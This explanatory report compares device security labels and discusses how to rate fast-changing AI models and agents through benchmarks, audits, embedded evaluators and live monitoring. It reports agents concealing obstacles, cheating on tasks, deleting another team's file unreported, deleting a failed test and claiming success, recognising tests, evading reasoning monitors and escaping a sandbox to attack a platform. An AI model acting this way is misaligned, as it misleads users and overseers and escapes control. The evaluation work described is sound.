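A camera or baby monitor can become insecure without any change to the device when attackers discover a new weakness. Security labels for such devices are therefore a close parallel to AI labels, which must account for drift. Singapore and the United States have taken different approaches to these security labels.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020. The label has four levels. For level 1, the manufacturer declares that a device meets basic requirements, such as not having the same default password as every other unit. Level 2 adds a declaration about how the manufacturer develops and maintains the product. For level 3, an independent laboratory also analyses the device's software, and for level 4, the laboratory tries to break into the device.

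In July 2023, the United States announced its Cyber Trust Mark, a single mark for products that meet the requirements. According to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), it will come with a QR code that links to information such as how long the manufacturer promises security support.

| | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Four | One |
| Who checks | The manufacturer at levels 1 and 2, with independent laboratories added at levels 3 and 4 | Approved laboratories and label administrators |
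| Duration | As long as the device gets security updates, up to three years | Renewal every three years (proposed) |
| Voluntary? | Yes, except for Wi-Fi routers | Yes |
| Uptake | More than 200 products in the first two years | No labelled products on sale yet |

The American scheme has spent more than three years setting up its institutions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the regulator in charge, adopted the basic rules in March 2024. By January 2026, the FCC (2026) had conditionally approved 11 private organisations to administer the label. It had also chosen the testing company UL Solutions as lead administrator, responsible for developing the standards and test procedures.

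UL Solutions withdrew as lead administrator of the FCC's cyber label program in December 2025, after the FCC's chairman raised concerns about its ties to China. Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former White House adviser, had defended the company, arguing that it had laboratories around the world and that the government could simply require it to test outside China. The FCC replaced UL Solutions with an industry group in April 2026, as it announced in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026).

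The FCC is collecting comments on the details until 23 December 2026. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) lists the open questions, including the label's design, renewals, checks on products already on sale, and what should happen if an administrator withdraws. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, security cameras and products marketed to children, which could do more harm if hacked. The commissioner in charge wants labels on products in 2027, but the security requirements and test methods are still unsettled, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*.

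Singapore probably moved faster partly because its first two levels need no laboratory test. It also made level 1 compulsory for Wi-Fi routers, which guaranteed some uptake. Politics contributed to the American delay, so the comparison doesn't prove that a scheme with several levels is always quicker to launch. The comparison also shows how much a label depends on its administrators. If an AI label relies on one organisation to write the tests, it needs a plan for replacing that organisation.

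Manufacturers may also hesitate to use the American mark because they could be sued over it. Wiley points out that the FCC has not protected participants from lawsuits, so a company whose labelled camera is hacked could still face claims over the security it advertised. The same risk could discourage false claims on AI labels, but it could also make honest providers reluctant to take part.

A buyer who knows Singapore's scheme can tell from a product's level whether a laboratory was involved. In several AI schemes, by contrast, a self-declared grade can look the same as an independently tested one. An AI label could use similar levels, from a provider's declaration to an independent test of the system. The requirements would be harder to copy. Checking whether a camera has its own password gives a yes-or-no answer, and the same check makes sense for almost any connected device, but a fairness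 test for a hiring tool would be of little use for a chatbot or a medical scanner.

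## Rating general-purpose models and agents that keep changing

An assessor who tests a hiring tool knows what the tool is for, but a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no single use. One company may build a hiring tool on it, another a tutor, and a third an agent, which is a system that carries out whole tasks by itself using, for example, a web browser or a company's files.

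These models also change every few months. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Version 5.1 followed on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), and version 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps were 12 and 10 weeks, so a label that took three months to award would describe a version that Anthropic had already replaced.

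### One model under two names

Anthropic sells its November model as two products, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone may use it, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. A label for the underlying model would give both products the same grade for resistance to misuse, even though their safeguards differ.

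Safeguards can affect ordinary work too. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding and other computer tasks. The two had identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable lost the points because its cybersecurity safeguards were triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

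A product may contain more than one model. When Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards sent questions on some topics to an older fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A grade for Fable 5 would have covered both models and the filter that chose between them. For version 5.1, paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model, so an assessor who tested only the main model would have missed all of them.

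Written instructions can also change a grade. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company's two November models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

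Suppose a company asks an agent to add up sales from four files, but one is missing. The agent might report the missing file if it has the added instructions, but without them it might present the total of three files as the total of four. A company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 Sol and writes its own instructions can't assume it will get the Codex result.

A useful label would therefore have to record a configuration as well as a version.

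| Part of the configuration | What the label should record | What a change could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, not only the family name | Any grade |
| Safeguards | The filters, and any other model that may answer instead | Resistance to misuse, quality of ordinary work |
| Instructions | The standing instructions the agent gets before each task | Honest reporting of problems |
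| Tools and permissions | Whether the agent can, for example, delete files or send payments | How much harm a mistake can do |

Even the exact version tested can be hard to establish. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements. If so, those testers judged a version that customers never got. An assessor who tests a model before its release should check afterwards that the developer released the same version.

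A model with five versions a year, two sets of safeguards and ten sets of tools has 100 possible configurations, and nobody will assess them all. It seems more realistic for the developer to have a few standard configurations assessed, and for each company that builds on one to test what it has added.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The security start-up Gray Swan launched a public rating of this kind, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, each on one model. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on new releases and publishes every result. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It also runs public competitions to find new attacks, which should help keep the tests up to date.

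One benchmark measures reward hacking, or passing the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The benchmark also counts tampering with the scoring program as cheating.

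The published rate is the average over 25 scenarios, and 20 models have one. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
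| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A label for a developer or model family would be nearly useless here, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. People relying on an old grade would trust a model too little if an update had improved it, and too much if an update had made it worse. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5.

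Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and every average would be a multiple of 0.8%. Opus 5.5's average of 4.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably have several variants, which would bring the total above 125 runs.

Researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to detect cheating, but both can be unreliable, as Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. He instead plants known shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can detect automatically when an agent takes one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts. He also uses the method to study whether warnings in an agent's instructions prevent kinds of cheating that the warnings don't mention, which is directly relevant to how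 many kinds of cheating a fix like the one in Codex can prevent.

The benchmarks can also rank models quite differently. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A buyer whose agent reads emails from strangers may care more about prompt injection than about reward hacking, and a single overall grade would hide how a model did on each.

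According to the tracker, a single attempt to break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of success. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. A label should therefore state how many attempts a grade assumes.

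Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. No developer pays for its place in the table, so Gray Swan avoids the incentive that TRUSTe had. Developers also can't hide a bad result by declining to display it, as they can with a voluntary traffic light. But Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also rates. A second organisation should repeat some of the tests, although neither fact shows that the results are biased.

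Under the update rule, each result belongs to a named release, charts show measurement dates, and a public changelog lists corrections and additions. An old result therefore remains true of the old release, but a buyer may learn little from it about an agent with different instructions and tools.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an assessor gives an agent 300 tasks and it never cheats. An agent that cheats on 1% of tasks would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of completing all 300 honestly. At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean record therefore rules out cheating rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. After n clean runs, the highest rate that can't be ruled out at that level is roughly 3 ÷ n.

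| Clean runs | Highest rate still possible | Failures in 10,000 real tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

An agent that passed all 300 tests could therefore still fail about 100 times a month at a company where it handles 10,000 customer requests a month.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the runs are independent. An assessor could also reach 300 runs by repeating 25 scenarios 12 times each, but an agent may behave in much the same way each time it meets the same scenario. In the extreme case, the 300 runs provide only 25 independent results, and 25 clean results are compatible with a rate of up to 11%. A label should state the number of different scenarios next to the number of runs.

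The tracker's estimates can still be quite uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's rate is 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is just above that interval and has its own margin of error, so the two models may be closer than the ranking suggests. If a label gave a B for rates from 1% to 5% and a C for rates from 5% to 10%, the data would be too imprecise to determine which grade Opus 5.5 deserved.

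Updates increase the amount of testing needed. If a new version doubles the true rate from 1% to 2%, an assessor would need about 2,300 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Retesting 100 tasks after every update would catch a severe deterioration in behaviour, but it would usually miss a doubling of this size.

More runs also don't help with conditions the assessor left out. If all 300 tasks were in English and every file was where it should be, the result is weak evidence of how the system will handle Italian customers or missing files. For an agent, the untested conditions include every new tool a buyer connects to it.

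### When a model recognises the test

Almost all tests differ from real use in ways a model may notice, and recent models more often show signs of recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the November models, includes this finding for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model may notice an invented company name or a suspiciously easy opportunity to cheat. It can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which were deliberately programmed to detect emissions tests.

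A certificate based on tests relies on the system behaving the same way afterwards. Suppose a model never cheats when it recognises a test, but cheats on 5% of the tasks it takes to be real. The table compares two versions that differ only in how well they recognise tests.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model recognises | 60% | 90% |
| Cheating when it does not recognise a test | 5% | 5% |
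| Cheating the assessor measures | 2% | 0.5% |
| Cheating in real use | 5% | 5% |

The newer version would get a better grade even though its behaviour in real use had not improved, and more runs would only make the assessor more confident in that incorrect result.

These figures assume the worst case, but a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would otherwise. It might also cheat more readily in a test because no real person would be harmed, and then the certificate would be too harsh. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, at 0.8%. Its awareness of tests is a reason not to treat that rate as a forecast for real use without further evidence, but it is not evidence that the rate is wrong.

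An assessor can check whether a model cheats less when it recognises a test by running the same tasks with and without clues that it is being tested. If the cheating rate rises when the clues are removed, the rate measured with them was too low. Tests built from real work probably also contain fewer clues. OpenAI tried such tests with an earlier model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from the company's internal use of Codex.

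Assessors can also read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, and count how often it mentions being tested. This count may be too low, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A certificate should still report the count, because a clean record is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model mentioned the test in half of the runs.

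### Yearly audits and evaluators inside the company

Reviewing the developer regularly is one way to address the limits of testing a single version. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

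A yearly audit is a good way to check whether a developer keeps its promises. An auditor can compare the list of releases with the list of safety tests, look for missing reports and ask what happened after a bad result. Because the audits are compulsory, they are also less prone to adverse selection than the TRUSTe seal was.

At Anthropic's pace in 2026, a developer would release four or five versions of a model between audits. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a good audit of the company would not show how the latest version of the model behaves.

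Some evaluators want to work inside AI companies all year. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A label on the finished product would not have revealed it either, for the same reason.

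GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Evaluators would begin with how the developer monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned.

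Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims. For example, if a developer claimed that its monitors cover every agent it runs, the evaluator would look for an agent that isn't monitored. Testing specific claims is a better basis for a public statement than a general impression of good management, because a reader can see which claim held up and when somebody last checked it.

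Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic adds that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess.

Evaluators with this kind of access can see failed experiments and ignored warnings that no outside test would reveal. But a company that grants access voluntarily can presumably end it, and evaluators who write a harsh report might not be invited back. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the independence of outside evaluators and the state of the science they rely on. Apollo Research, which is itself working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access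 or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. Legally required audits would at least not depend on the developer's goodwill.

### Monitoring real use and letting grades expire

Someone has to examine real sessions to measure what agents do for customers every day, because neither a yearly audit nor a quarterly report measures this. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. She and her colleagues found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of sessions and severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2%, with some possible overlap. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then said the tests had been converted.

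With 8,600 sessions, the sampling error on a rate of 2% is about 0.3 percentage points. The requests are also real, so the model is less likely to treat them as a test. But the result describes these users and agents, and a hospital's scheduling agent may behave quite differently.

The usefulness of monitoring depends on how accurately it detects failures. Suppose agents misreport success in 200 of 10,000 sessions, and an automatic monitor catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of honest sessions. It will raise 180 correct alarms and 196 false ones. A grade based on the number of alarms would assume a failure rate of about 3.8%, nearly double the true rate of 2%, so people need to check samples of both flagged and unflagged sessions. Monitoring also finds failures only after they happen, which is tolerable for a misleading status report but too late if a model has already helped someone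 with a biological weapon.

A grade that expires could combine these methods. The EU's AI Act and the MISSION KI standard both leave someone to judge whether an update is significant enough to require a new assessment. A label for a general-purpose model could have a stricter and simpler rule. The grade would lapse after 90 days, or sooner if the developer changed the version, the safeguards or the standing instructions, or if monitoring showed that the failure rate had risen.

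The last condition needs a threshold. Suppose the grade assumes a failure rate of 1%, and reviewers check 300 randomly chosen sessions every week. They would expect three failures a week, and the scheme might suspend the grade if they found eight or more.

| True failure rate | Chance of suspension in a given week |
|---|---|
| 1% (as the grade assumes) | About 1% |
| 2% | About 26% |
| 3% | About 68% |

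If the rate tripled, the scheme would probably detect it within two weeks. If it doubled, detection would take about four weeks on average, still much faster than waiting for the next yearly audit. A lower threshold would shorten these times but would lead to more good products being suspended by chance.

The rule must also cover the days after an update, when the new version is on sale but not yet fully tested. During that time, the label should show "not yet assessed" instead of the old grade. However, a developer might then delay an urgent security fix to keep its grade. To reduce this risk, the scheme could give such fixes a short grace period, during which the label shows the old grade, the date of the change and the deadline for the new test.
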